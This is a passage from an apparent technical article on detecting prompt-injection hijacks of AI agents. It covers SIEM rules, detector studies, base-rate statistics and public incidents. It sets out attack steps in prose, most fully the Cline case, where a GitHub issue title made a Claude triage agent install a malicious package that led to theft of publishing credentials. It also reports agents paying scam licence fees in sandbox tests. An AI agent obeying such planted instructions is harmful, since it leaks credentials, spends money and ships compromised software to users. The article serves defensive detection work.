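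The sample log already has a session ID, a request ID and a user ID, and singhabhi says the user ID also reaches Defender's alerts. Joining on the user ID would make the query do what the text describes. Joining on the session or request ID would be better still if the alerts carry those IDs, because one person may have several sessions open. The query should also require the failed check to come before the behaviour that triggered the alert.

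Another query does join on the user. It combines failed AI requests with failed sign-ins, and singhabhi treats a match as a probable account compromise. But the user ID in the sample log is `user_550e8400`, while the sign-in field it must match usually holds a name that looks like an email address. Unless the developer records the same form in both places, the query won't find anyone. The one-hour limit also applies only to the application log, so a match could involve a much older failed sign-in, depending on how far back the rule searches. A mistyped password and a false alarm from the guardrail would be enough to produce a match.

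A third rule's time window does not match the rule's description. singhabhi describes the rule as detecting three injection attempts within ten minutes, but the query groups alerts by day, so three alerts spread over a working day would trigger it. These faults are all easy to repair once noticed. An operator should test each rule with a staged attack and with pairs of events that should not match, such as events from two users of one application.

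singhabhi's dashboard design also has a place for the red-team status of the deployed model. The query printed with it counts only passed and failed checks. Test results would therefore appear on the same screen as the other evidence, but no rule would use them to interpret an alert.

### The Elastic SIEM study

In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026) measured how much a SIEM adds to a keyword filter. They placed a gateway in front of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, and sent the gateway's records to Elastic's SIEM. They used four rules to detect patterns within 60 seconds: repeated phrases such as "ignore instructions", an unusual rate of refusals, a sudden jump in length, and risky source documents that appeared in more than two sessions.

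Alshammari and Alsaleh then added a one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector that fits a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. It used seven features of each interaction, including its length, the model's response time and the entropy of the response, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They trained it on 1,200 benign interactions and tested the whole system on 900 malicious and 200 benign prompts. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious prompts that the system flagged.

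| Set-up | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Precision | Recall | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 | 414 | 0.988 | 0.540 | 46.0% |
| With SIEM rules | 567 | 333 | 0.976 | 0.630 | 37.0% |
| With anomaly detector | 729 | 171 | 0.971 | 0.810 | 19.0% |

Alshammari and Alsaleh define the attack success rate as the share of malicious prompts that produced a harmful response, judged from the model's output. Yet in all three set-ups it exactly equals the share of attacks that the detectors missed. For example, the 171 missed prompts are 19.0% of 900. If the two rates had been measured separately, they would be unlikely to match in all three set-ups, because the model would presumably have refused some of the prompts that the detectors missed. The reported success rate is probably just the miss rate, so it is of little use for estimating how many attacks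 worked.

This was also a test of prompts sent to a chat model. Some of the attacks were hidden in retrieved documents, but no agent sent an email or changed a file, and Alshammari and Alsaleh leave agents that use tools to future work. The rules added 81 detections, 41 of them from the rule about refusals. A burst of refusals is good evidence of an attack, but it also means that the model is resisting. The rule about risky documents, which comes closest to linking sessions through planted content, added only five detections.

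The system gives an interaction its highest priority when a rule and the anomaly detector both fire. However, the recall of 0.810 is the share of attacks flagged by at least one layer. An operator who acted only when two layers agreed would catch fewer attacks, and these results don't show how many fewer.

False alarms would be a serious problem in daily use. The full system wrongly flagged 22 of the 200 benign prompts, or 11%. At that rate, an organisation with 10,000 queries a day would get about 1,100 false alarms a day, or 33,000 a month, not the 110 a month that Alshammari and Alsaleh estimate. If each takes 15 minutes to review, as they assume, staff would need 275 hours to review each day's false alarms. The system's precision of 0.971 was measured on a test set in which 82% of the prompts were malicious, and it would be far lower where attacks are rare.

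### AScope

AScope, a research system from Zhejiang University, joins an agent's actions with events in the operating system. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this might help. A malicious email leads a planning agent to ask a second agent for staff addresses and a third to send messages to them. The database query, the calls between agents and the emails each look legitimate, so the attack is visible only in the path that connects them.

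AScope builds a graph whose nodes are agents, processes, files and network addresses. The edges are timestamped events, such as one agent calling another or a process reading a file. It matches the agent and operating system logs by time and converts the names in both to a common form. On a busy machine, several sessions may read files within the same second, so an operator would also want to know which process belongs to which agent.

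The system then scores paths through the graph. A language model first picks out sensitive items in each event, such as passwords and contact details. Each item has a base score for its type, plus additions for warning signs such as an external destination. The rest of the calculation is:

event score = sum of the item scores × weight of the operation × (1 + β if the destination is untrusted)

path score = sum of (event score × γ^time before the last event)

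β sets how much an untrusted destination raises the score. γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes older events count for less. Cai and colleagues set the base scores and operation weights by averaging risk ratings that people gave to sample records. A password has a base score of 0.96 and contact details 0.68. Calls between agents have a weight of 0.31, file operations 0.79 and network operations 0.78.

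The table applies these published averages to a three-event attack in which the email agent gets a file from a second agent. It leaves out the additions for warning signs and uses invented values of 1 for β and 0.9 per minute for γ.

| Event | Minutes before the end | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent passes an outside address to a file agent | 2 | 0.68 × 0.31 × 0.9² | 0.17 |
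| File agent reads a file containing a password | 1 | 0.96 × 0.79 × 0.9 | 0.68 |
| A process sends the password to an untrusted address | 0 | 0.96 × 0.78 × 2 | 1.50 |
| Whole path | | | 2.35 |

If the destination were on the trusted list, the last event would contribute 0.75 and the path would score 1.60. AScope uses the score to rank paths, not as a probability, and passes the highest-scoring paths to a supervisor, a language model that decides whether each one is an attack. The supervisor checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data went to an untrusted destination, and whether anything gained privileges it shouldn't have.

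The discount for older events works poorly for attacks that use memory. With the values above, an event an hour before the end keeps less than 0.2% of its score, so a note saved on Monday adds almost nothing to a path that ends on Thursday. The supervisor could still recognise the note's role if it received the path, but the path might rank too low to be sent. An operator could measure the gap in events instead of minutes, or exempt memory entries from the discount.

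Cai and colleagues tested the joined graph on ten attack scenarios that they built themselves, and marked by hand which nodes and paths belonged to each attack. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes and wrongly marked two others. It recovered 13 of the 23 attack paths and reported three false ones. These results give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 85.3% for nodes and 66.7% for paths. (The counts for individual scenarios add up to four false paths, which would make the path score 65%.)

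AScope was fairly good at finding which files, agents and addresses an attack involved, but it recovered the complete route in only a little more than half of the cases. Cai and colleagues say it sometimes merged paths that met at the same node. Merging them is probably acceptable when staff are trying to contain an attack, but less so when they need to know which of two emails caused it.

Joining the records seems to account for much of the result. When Cai and colleagues gave the same supervisor the raw logs without the graph, its node score fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. This is encouraging evidence for linking records before asking a model to interpret them, but it comes from only ten scenarios from one research team. The full analysis of about 2,000 log entries took 52 to 197 seconds per scenario, depending on the model. That is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for each email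 to wait for it.

The joined graph has not been comparably tested on ordinary work, because all ten scenarios contained attacks. A second experiment used 645 AgentDojo sessions, which have no operating-system events. AScope and Meta's AlignmentCheck, running on the same model, each caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks, but AScope also flagged 22.7% of the other sessions, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Cai and colleagues attribute this to difficulty distinguishing agents that had only read an injection from those that had carried it out. They suggest that operating-system evidence would help, which is plausible, but this experiment couldn't test that.

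Neither AScope nor the Elastic system uses penetration-test findings, so neither tests the three-way join. An operator could add findings to AScope by raising the score of any path that matches an open finding. The operator would have to base the size of the increase on data about how often ordinary sessions match the same finding, because a description as broad as "reads an email, then sends a document" would raise the score of much normal office work.

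## How much confidence the combined evidence deserves

Once the SIEM has joined a flag, an alert and a test finding into one incident, the analyst must judge how likely it is that an attacker hijacked the agent. That depends on how good the detectors are and on how rare successful attacks are, though the rarity is easy to forget.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Three numbers determine precision, the share of alerts that are true. The base rate, π, is the share of all sessions in which an attack succeeds. The true-positive rate, T, is the share of hijacked sessions that trigger the alert, and the false-positive rate, F, is the share of all other sessions that trigger it. True alerts then make up π × T of all sessions and false alerts (1 − π) × F, so:

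precision = (π × T) ÷ (π × T + (1 − π) × F)

If a company's agents run 100,000 sessions and attackers hijack one in 1,000, there are 100 hijacked sessions. A guardrail that flags 60% of those and 2% of the others produces 60 true flags and 1,998 false ones. Without other evidence, a flagged session therefore has about a 3% chance of having been hijacked.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the same problem for computer networks. Its example is a small office network that writes a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one entry in 100,000 would have a precision of about 66%. Catching only 70% of intrusions would reduce precision to 58%, whereas wrongly flagging one entry in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even if the detector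 caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits what a detector can do, and doubted that staff would keep responding to alarms if even half of them were false.

If 2% of prompts are attacks, the same formula gives a precision of about 0.13 for the hybrid system that Alshammari and Alsaleh tested, because the system wrongly flagged 11% of benign prompts.

All three rates must use the same unit, here the session. If the agent reads twenty emails per session, the company's guardrail can wrongly flag only about one email in 1,000 to keep its false-alarm rate per session at 2%.

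### How the signals combine

Combining several signals is easier with odds. Odds of 1 to 999 are the same as a probability of one in 1,000. Each signal's likelihood ratio is T ÷ F. If the signals err independently, the analyst can multiply the ratios:

odds after the signals = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

The company's three signals have these rates. They are illustrative, although the runtime figures match those of a real detector described below.

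| Signal | T | F | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a hijack after adding this signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation flag | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 3% |
| Runtime alert | 0.68 | 0.045 | 15 | 31% |
| Matching test finding | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 82% |

No signal is convincing alone, but together they raise the probability of a hijack from 0.1% to about 82%. That is high enough to justify suspending the email agent's send tool while someone reads the trace.

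Investigating only when all three signals agree would still be a mistake, because a hijacked session has only about a 20% chance (0.60 × 0.68 × 0.50) of producing all three. This rule would therefore miss about four attacks in five. The table below sorts the 100,000 sessions by the signals they contain, again assuming independent errors. The last column shows how many of the 100 attacks an analyst would find by starting at the top and working down.

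| Signals in the session | Hijacked | Other | Share hijacked | Attacks found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 4 | 82% | 20 |
| Flag and alert | 20 | 85 | 19% | 41 |
| Flag and match | 10 | 95 | 9% | 50 |
| Alert and match | 14 | 220 | 6% | 64 |
| Flag only | 10 | 1,813 | 0.5% | 74 |
| Alert only | 14 | 4,185 | 0.3% | 87 |
| Match only | 6 | 4,675 | 0.1% | 94 |
| None | 6 | 88,822 | 0.01% | 100 |

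Staff who open every trace with at least two signals would read about 470 of the 100,000 and find 64 attacks. At 10,000 sessions a day, that is 47 traces a day, which seems manageable for a security team. If they also read the traces in the next row down, they would have more than 1,800 extra traces to read and would find ten more attacks. So it makes sense to use the combined evidence to decide which traces to read first, and the available staff time to decide where to stop.

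The response can also vary with the probability. Opening a trace takes little effort and is reasonable at 6%, but suspending an agent that forty people rely on should probably require a higher figure. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them.

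In the second row, the lack of a matching penetration-test finding lowers the probability from 31% to 19%. A drop that large is justified only if the testers have already found about half of the attacks that work. If they have tested very little, few real attacks will match a finding, so the lack of a match should hardly change the probability.

The prior probability needs as much care as the ratios. If attackers hijack one session in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, all three signals together raise the probability of a hijack to only 31%. But the analyst often knows something that raises the prior probability for a particular session. Suppose forty colleagues received the same malicious email, and it hijacked a copy of the agent in 12 of 50 replays. The prior probability for each of their sessions is then about 24%, and a runtime alert alone raises it to about 83%.

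### When the signals share a cause of error

The 82% figure depends on false flags and false alerts being unrelated, and they often won't be. For example, the guardrail may flag the accountant's emailed request for the tax document. If the employee then tells the agent to send the document, the runtime detector may raise an alert about a confidential attachment going to an outside address, and both errors will have come from the same ordinary email.

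If the runtime detector fires on 30% of the sessions that the guardrail wrongly flags, instead of 4.5%, the alert's likelihood ratio in flagged sessions falls from 15 to about 2.3 (0.68 ÷ 0.30). The probability of an attack after all three signals then falls from 82% to about 40%. Measuring each detector separately would not reveal this, because the runtime detector's overall false-positive rate could still be 4.5%.

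The test finding can also overlap with the alert. An analyst matches a finding partly on the tools the agent used, and an unusual tool call may have raised the alert. If half of all false alerts with a flag also matched the finding, the match would add nothing, and the probability would go back to 31%. A more specific finding should overlap less with the alert.

The operator can look for shared causes by counting the sessions that have both a flag and an alert. If errors were independent, there would be about 131 among the company's 100,000 sessions. With the 30% overlap, there would be about 640. A count that high could also mean that attacks are more common than expected, so staff would have to read a sample to find out. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true positives. If most of the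 640 are requests for documents from a few known suppliers, the operator has found the shared cause.

Detectors can also miss the same attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap among four language-model judges and a layer of 174 pattern rules, all checking proposed agent actions. Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. The two judges both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those judges both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

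Yang also expressed the results as an equivalent number of independent layers. Under the stricter way of counting misses, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.9 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little, as a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to about 1.3 layers. Two passes from similar judges are therefore only slightly more reassuring than one.

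A detector's accuracy alone didn't predict how many more attacks it would catch when added to other detectors. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but caught none of the attacks that any group of three judges missed. An operator choosing another detector should check which currently missed attacks it would catch.

Yang's study found no correlation between the errors of the rules and those of the judges, but could not establish that they were independent. The errors overlapped more on a set of risky commands from another team. Nobody tested attacks adapted to get past the checks. The results above also cover only missed attacks, so they don't show how often the rules and judges raise false alarms together.

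One judge was uncertain about 47 of the 560 actions and sent them for human review. Five conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these as catches or misses. An operator whose guardrail has a "review" verdict should decide how to count it before calculating any rates, and should count it as a catch only if someone actually reviews the flagged actions.

### What published detector scores leave out

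Detectors' published results usually come from test sets in which attacks are far more common than in any real organisation. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, an October 2026 study by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agent behaviour, including Zavrak's and the one for LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that mixed attacked and ordinary samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Six did not test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only in part. Only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector. The researchers found the papers through targeted searches, so they may have missed some.

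They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medical work. They used AgentDojo's recorded runs of five older models, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones. They trained several simple detectors, setting each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also ran AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor for actions that don't fit the user's request, using its released prompt and decision rule.

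The table shows results on AgentDrift. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a hijacked session above an ordinary one. The last column gives the result of the precision formula at the base rate of the company above.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 0.003 |
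| Classifier using behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 0.015 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 0.004 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 0.003 |

At a 2% attack rate, the second classifier would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one, despite its AUROC of 0.879. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. The worked example uses the neural network's runtime rates.

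Precision also depended heavily on which harmless sessions were in the test. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The second classifier wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 with only the ordinary sessions, 0.076 with the benchmark's mixture and 0.039 with only the hard negatives. An email agent that often sends documents to outsiders will probably produce more hard negatives than one that mostly writes summaries, so the same detector could have very different precision on the two agents.

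Failed attacks also trigger alerts. Of 4,987 AgentDojo sessions in which the attack failed, AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% when running on Llama and 6.3% when running on Claude. These alerts point to real attempts, but they are false positives for someone looking for active exploitation. During a large campaign, they could easily outnumber all other alerts.

#### New tools

Abbasi and colleagues next hid a growing share of the tool names from the trained detectors to simulate an agent acquiring tools missing from the training data. The neural network was the best of the three trained detectors in the table when all the names were visible, but its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below both classifiers, when none were. The AUROC of the classifier using behaviour and tool counts fell from 0.879 to 0.787, while that of the classifier using behaviour alone stayed at 0.830. The ranking changed when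 roughly half of the tool calls involved unknown tools.

The network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At that rate, even a detector that caught every attack would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. In the worked example, an alert that had multiplied the odds of an attack by 15 would provide almost no evidence after the operator gave the agent a new set of tools, even though the alert would look the same.

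Much of the loss in performance came from a gap in training. The network had an input reserved for unknown tools but had not been trained on any, so its output for them was almost arbitrary. When the researchers replaced a random fifth of the tool names during training, the network's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, although its AUROC still fell to 0.794. The problem with thresholds went beyond this gap, because they also failed for a detector that represents tools by the meaning of their names and so doesn't have it.

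Unfamiliar tasks caused much less trouble in AgentDrift, where all the tasks in a domain use the same tools and detectors lost little or no performance. Zavrak's metadata detector, however, had performed much worse on tasks kept out of training. New tools may therefore be a better reason than new tasks for an operator to retest a detector.

#### A second benchmark

Detectors trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The classifier using behaviour and tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so an alert from it would not help an analyst judge whether a session had been hijacked. The task was learnable, since the same types of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on AgentDojo.

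A simple classifier that read all the text in a session shows what probably went wrong. It scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 on AgentDojo when trained on each, but only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, it had learned the templates behind the synthetic sessions. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases, which a real attacker has no reason to use, appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. Attackers can also influence some of the other features that detectors rely on, which is a further reason to distrust a high score on one benchmark.

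AlignmentCheck did much better. It wasn't trained on either benchmark, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. A monitor that checks whether an action serves the user's request may be measuring something closer to hijacking itself, though the researchers say their design can't prove that. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may somewhat overstate its performance.

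A detector that ranks sessions well can still produce mostly false alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked and 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, which gives a precision of 0.096 if 2% of sessions are attacks. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions and precision rose to 0.320, but with the same set-up, precision on AgentDrift was only 0.054. The researchers ran the prompt on finished sessions, without LlamaFirewall's input classifier or Meta's default model, so these figures don't describe the product as Meta ships it. Still, they differ enough from Meta's own false-positive rate of 2.5% to show that results depend heavily on the model and the data.

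The study covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with few harmless AgentDojo sessions and no adaptive attackers. It can't establish which difference between the benchmarks caused the trained detectors to fail. Its checklist for future evaluations has seven points, which an operator could also put to a vendor:

1. Report precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, alongside AUROC and a ranking measure adjusted for those rates.
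2. Say what kinds of harmless session lie behind each precision figure, and give separate error rates for each kind and each type of attack.
3. Report how many of the tool calls in the test involve tools from the training data, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Fix thresholds without looking at the test data, and hide some tool names during training if new tools are likely.
5. Compare the detector with a simple text classifier, and test any features that an attacker can influence.
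6. When a detector fails on a second benchmark, check whether it can learn that benchmark at all, and say how the test labels failed attacks.
7. Put ready-made monitors through the same tests, using the decision rule they come with.

### Measuring the rates on local traffic

Even a vendor that follows the whole checklist can't supply the rates for someone else's agents, so the operator has to measure them on its own sessions. The false-positive rate is easy to estimate when attacks are rare. Almost every alert is then false, so the share of all sessions that raise an alert is very close to the false-positive rate. In the worked example, 4.56% of sessions raise a runtime alert and the actual false-positive rate is 4.5%. Staff can get the alert share from the SIEM without labelling anything, and can calculate it separately for each agent and type of request.

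The operator can estimate the true-positive rate only from known attacks, mainly the replayed tests. If 25 of 40 successful test attacks raise a runtime alert, the estimate is 62.5%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 76%. That is precise enough for ranking alerts, though real attackers may use methods that are harder to detect than the testers'.

For the strongest combinations, staff can measure precision directly instead of using the formula. They will investigate every session with all three signals anyway, and precision is the share of those sessions that turn out to be real attacks. This method doesn't assume the signals are independent, so it still works when they share a cause. However, the sample will be small. If 20 of 25 such sessions prove to be real attacks, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 61% to 91%.

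These measurements go out of date when the agent's tools or work change. Moving the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal requires no labels, but it can leave most attacks undetected. When Abbasi and colleagues tried this for domains they had kept out of training, using 200 unlabelled sessions, the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate. Staff should therefore replay the test attacks after any such adjustment.

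### Estimating the attacks that both detectors missed

The base rate is the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because nobody counts the attacks that no detector caught. A method from wildlife research gives a rough estimate based on the overlap between two detectors. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes biologists who catch, tag and release some animals, then check how many animals in a second catch have tags. If most do, the population is probably not much larger than the first catch.

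Suppose investigators confirm 60 attacks that the guardrail flagged and 45 that the runtime detector caught, with 30 of them on both lists. The guardrail caught 30 of the runtime detector's 45, or two thirds. If it also caught two thirds of all attacks, there must have been 90:

estimated total = 60 × 45 ÷ 30 = 90

The two lists contain 75 different attacks, so about 15 more escaped both detectors. For small counts, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's estimate, a corrected version that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here the estimated total is 61 × 46 ÷ 31 − 1, or 89.5 attacks.

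Only confirmed attacks should go on the lists. A false alarm on one list will rarely match an entry on the other, so it increases that list's total without increasing the overlap. If 15 of the guardrail's 60 entries had been false alarms, the correct estimate would be 45 × 45 ÷ 30, or about 68, rather than 90.

Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low. Suppose another 60 attacks arrived through a calendar tool's description, which neither detector checks. Neither list would include them, so the three counts would stay the same and the formula would still give 90 when the true total was 150. More generally, when two detectors tend to catch and miss the same attacks, their overlap is larger than it would be by chance, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many attacks both missed.

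Yang's counts show how large the error can be, because the true total is known. Two judges each caught 501 of the 560 actions, and 471 were caught by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 533, which implies that the judges missed about two actions together, but they missed 29. The estimate was much closer when one judge was paired with the rules, which are less similar to it than the other judge is. The formula implies about eight joint misses for that pair, and the actual number was seven.

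*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) found a similar pattern for missing log entries. Theodoro replayed agent sessions while interrupting the two systems that delivered records of each tool call, then estimated how many actions had gone unrecorded. Because the interruptions hit both logs at once, estimates from those two logs alone were on average 54 actions too low, in runs of about 316 to 353 actions. The 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When the estimate also used a record of the system's final state, such as the files and sent messages that remained, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults. Theodoro stresses that bad estimates look the same as good ones, so the operator has to judge from the system's design whether two records are likely to fail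 together.

Adding detectors may not help, because they can all miss the same things. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners that search web applications for exposed passwords and keys. All nine missed the same 27 of 194 credentials (13.9%), which only manual analysis found.

The estimate of 15 missed attacks assumes that the two detectors' successes are unrelated, but the operator can at least test how much it depends on that assumption. If the odds that the guardrail catches an attack are twice as high when the runtime detector has caught it as when it hasn't, the estimate doubles to 30. For the two judges in Yang's study, the corresponding factor was about 15, which would raise the estimate to more than 200. It is safest to treat the estimate of 15 as a minimum.

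A different kind of evidence would help more than another calculation. The operator could compare the lists with complaints from people who received documents by mistake, or with an audit of outgoing mail. Staff could also read a random sample of sessions with no signals, though attacks are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If they read 3,000 and found no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the hijack rate would be about one in 1,000 sessions. At that rate, the roughly 89,000 silent sessions in the worked example could still include almost 90 undetected attacks.

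## Applying the method to real attacks

Most public reports of attacks on agents describe planted instructions. Few show that an agent obeyed them outside a test, and the two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse.

### Public counts of planted instructions

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from a security company, describes two campaigns. One used a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its off-screen text and search-engine metadata contained instructions for AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The other used a website that imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and contained instructions for models to treat it as the official site.

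Zscaler then tested the payment page on a web agent in a sandbox, giving the agent a payment tool and no spending limit. The agent paid when running on 4 of the 26 models. No real money was at risk, although Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact". The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from earlier schemes. The page also showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a payment of the right amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

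Zscaler's report therefore shows that someone planted text for a criminal purpose, but not that it harmed anyone. Yet the OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), whose AI-generated summary describes unauthorised payments and financial losses. An operator who estimated a base rate from entries like this would count sandbox results as attacks on real victims.

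The largest count comes from an academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. After review, they confirmed 12,075 of these as instructions to a model. The benign matches included tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Adding results from two services that scan the internet brought the total to about 15,400 instructions.

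Many of these weren't attacks on anyone's agent. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 were meant to identify bots, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. In tests, models complied at most 8% of the time, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when they received the page with its structure intact. The search could also have missed attacks that don't use the usual phrases, such as a payment request written as ordinary documentation.

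Planted text seems to be getting more common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's scans found a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) is closer to a count of attempts, because it covers prompts that the company's security products observed. Detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, while detections of short payloads stayed fairly stable. Check Point infers that indirect injection is growing, because planted instructions usually arrive inside long documents and web pages.

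That is plausible, but a detector that wrongly flagged one prompt in a hundred would produce a similar figure for May even if there were no attacks. Check Point also says that prompts have grown to include more outside content, which gives a detector more text to flag by mistake. And the detections don't show what the agents did next.

Criminals are also selling tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, sold by subscription from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. One sample invitation contains instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete the instruction, which is a good reason to save suspicious content when a guardrail first checks it. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale, so the sale of these tools is evidence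 that criminals are preparing for such attacks.

Zscaler, Check Point, Proofpoint and Forcepoint all sell security products, so they benefit if the threat looks large. Check Point's report also repeats the total from Khodayari and colleagues, so it is not a separate count. None of these sources gives a base rate for hijacked sessions.

### The theft of Cline's publishing credentials

One attack in early 2026 went much further. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025 its maintainers set up another agent, running Claude, to sort issues filed on GitHub. This setup put each issue's title directly into the model's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

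The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, published the attack and a timeline of attempts to report it. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker files an issue whose title tells the agent to install a "helper" package before continuing.
2. Installing the package runs the attacker's code on the agent's machine.
3. That code fills the project's shared cache, which holds files for reuse in later jobs, until GitHub deletes the genuine entries. It then plants altered ones.
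4. The nightly release job loads the altered files, and the attacker's code steals the credentials that the job uses to publish Cline.

In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude installed the package every time. The agent had limited permissions on GitHub and no access to the publishing credentials, so a review of its permissions could easily have missed the danger.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms the main dates in Khan's account. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) adds the attacker's activity in January, recovered from a public archive of GitHub events. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), published by the security company StepSecurity, gives the time of the first outside alert. Times are in UTC.

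| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness privately to Cline |
| 28 January, 03:51 | An account named "glthub-actions" files an issue with a planted instruction in its title, and closes it about five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the weakness, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
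| 9 February | Cline replaces its credentials but deletes the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active |
| 10 February | Someone emails Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials, and Khan tells Cline |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone uses the exposed token to publish Cline 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring flags the release |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

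Cline confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised token. The link between that token and the issue of 28 January is a strong inference. The issue copied Khan's technique, and within days the release jobs began failing in a way that matched a known sign of Cacheract, Khan's public tool for poisoning caches. But when Khan published, it was still unclear whether the attacker had entered through the issue-sorting agent. None of these accounts includes the agent's trace from that session, which would show whether it installed the package.

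The attacker's identity and motive are less certain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to someone hunting for security flaws, partly because it had tested a different attack on a New Relic repository that invited such research. The unauthorised release added one instruction, to install a legitimate agent program called OpenClaw. Whatever the motive, the release counts as active exploitation here because it put unwanted software on other people's machines and Cline hadn't authorised a test.

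Bargury also infers that the attacker learned the technique from Khan's practice copy of the project, and Khan confirmed that the copy had been public. Penetration testers should keep replays and their results private, because an attacker can learn how to carry out an attack from the same findings that help an analyst recognise it.

### What Cline's records could have shown

The table compares the records that existed at each step with others Cline could have kept. The last column and the description of the agent's log are inferences from how the attack worked.

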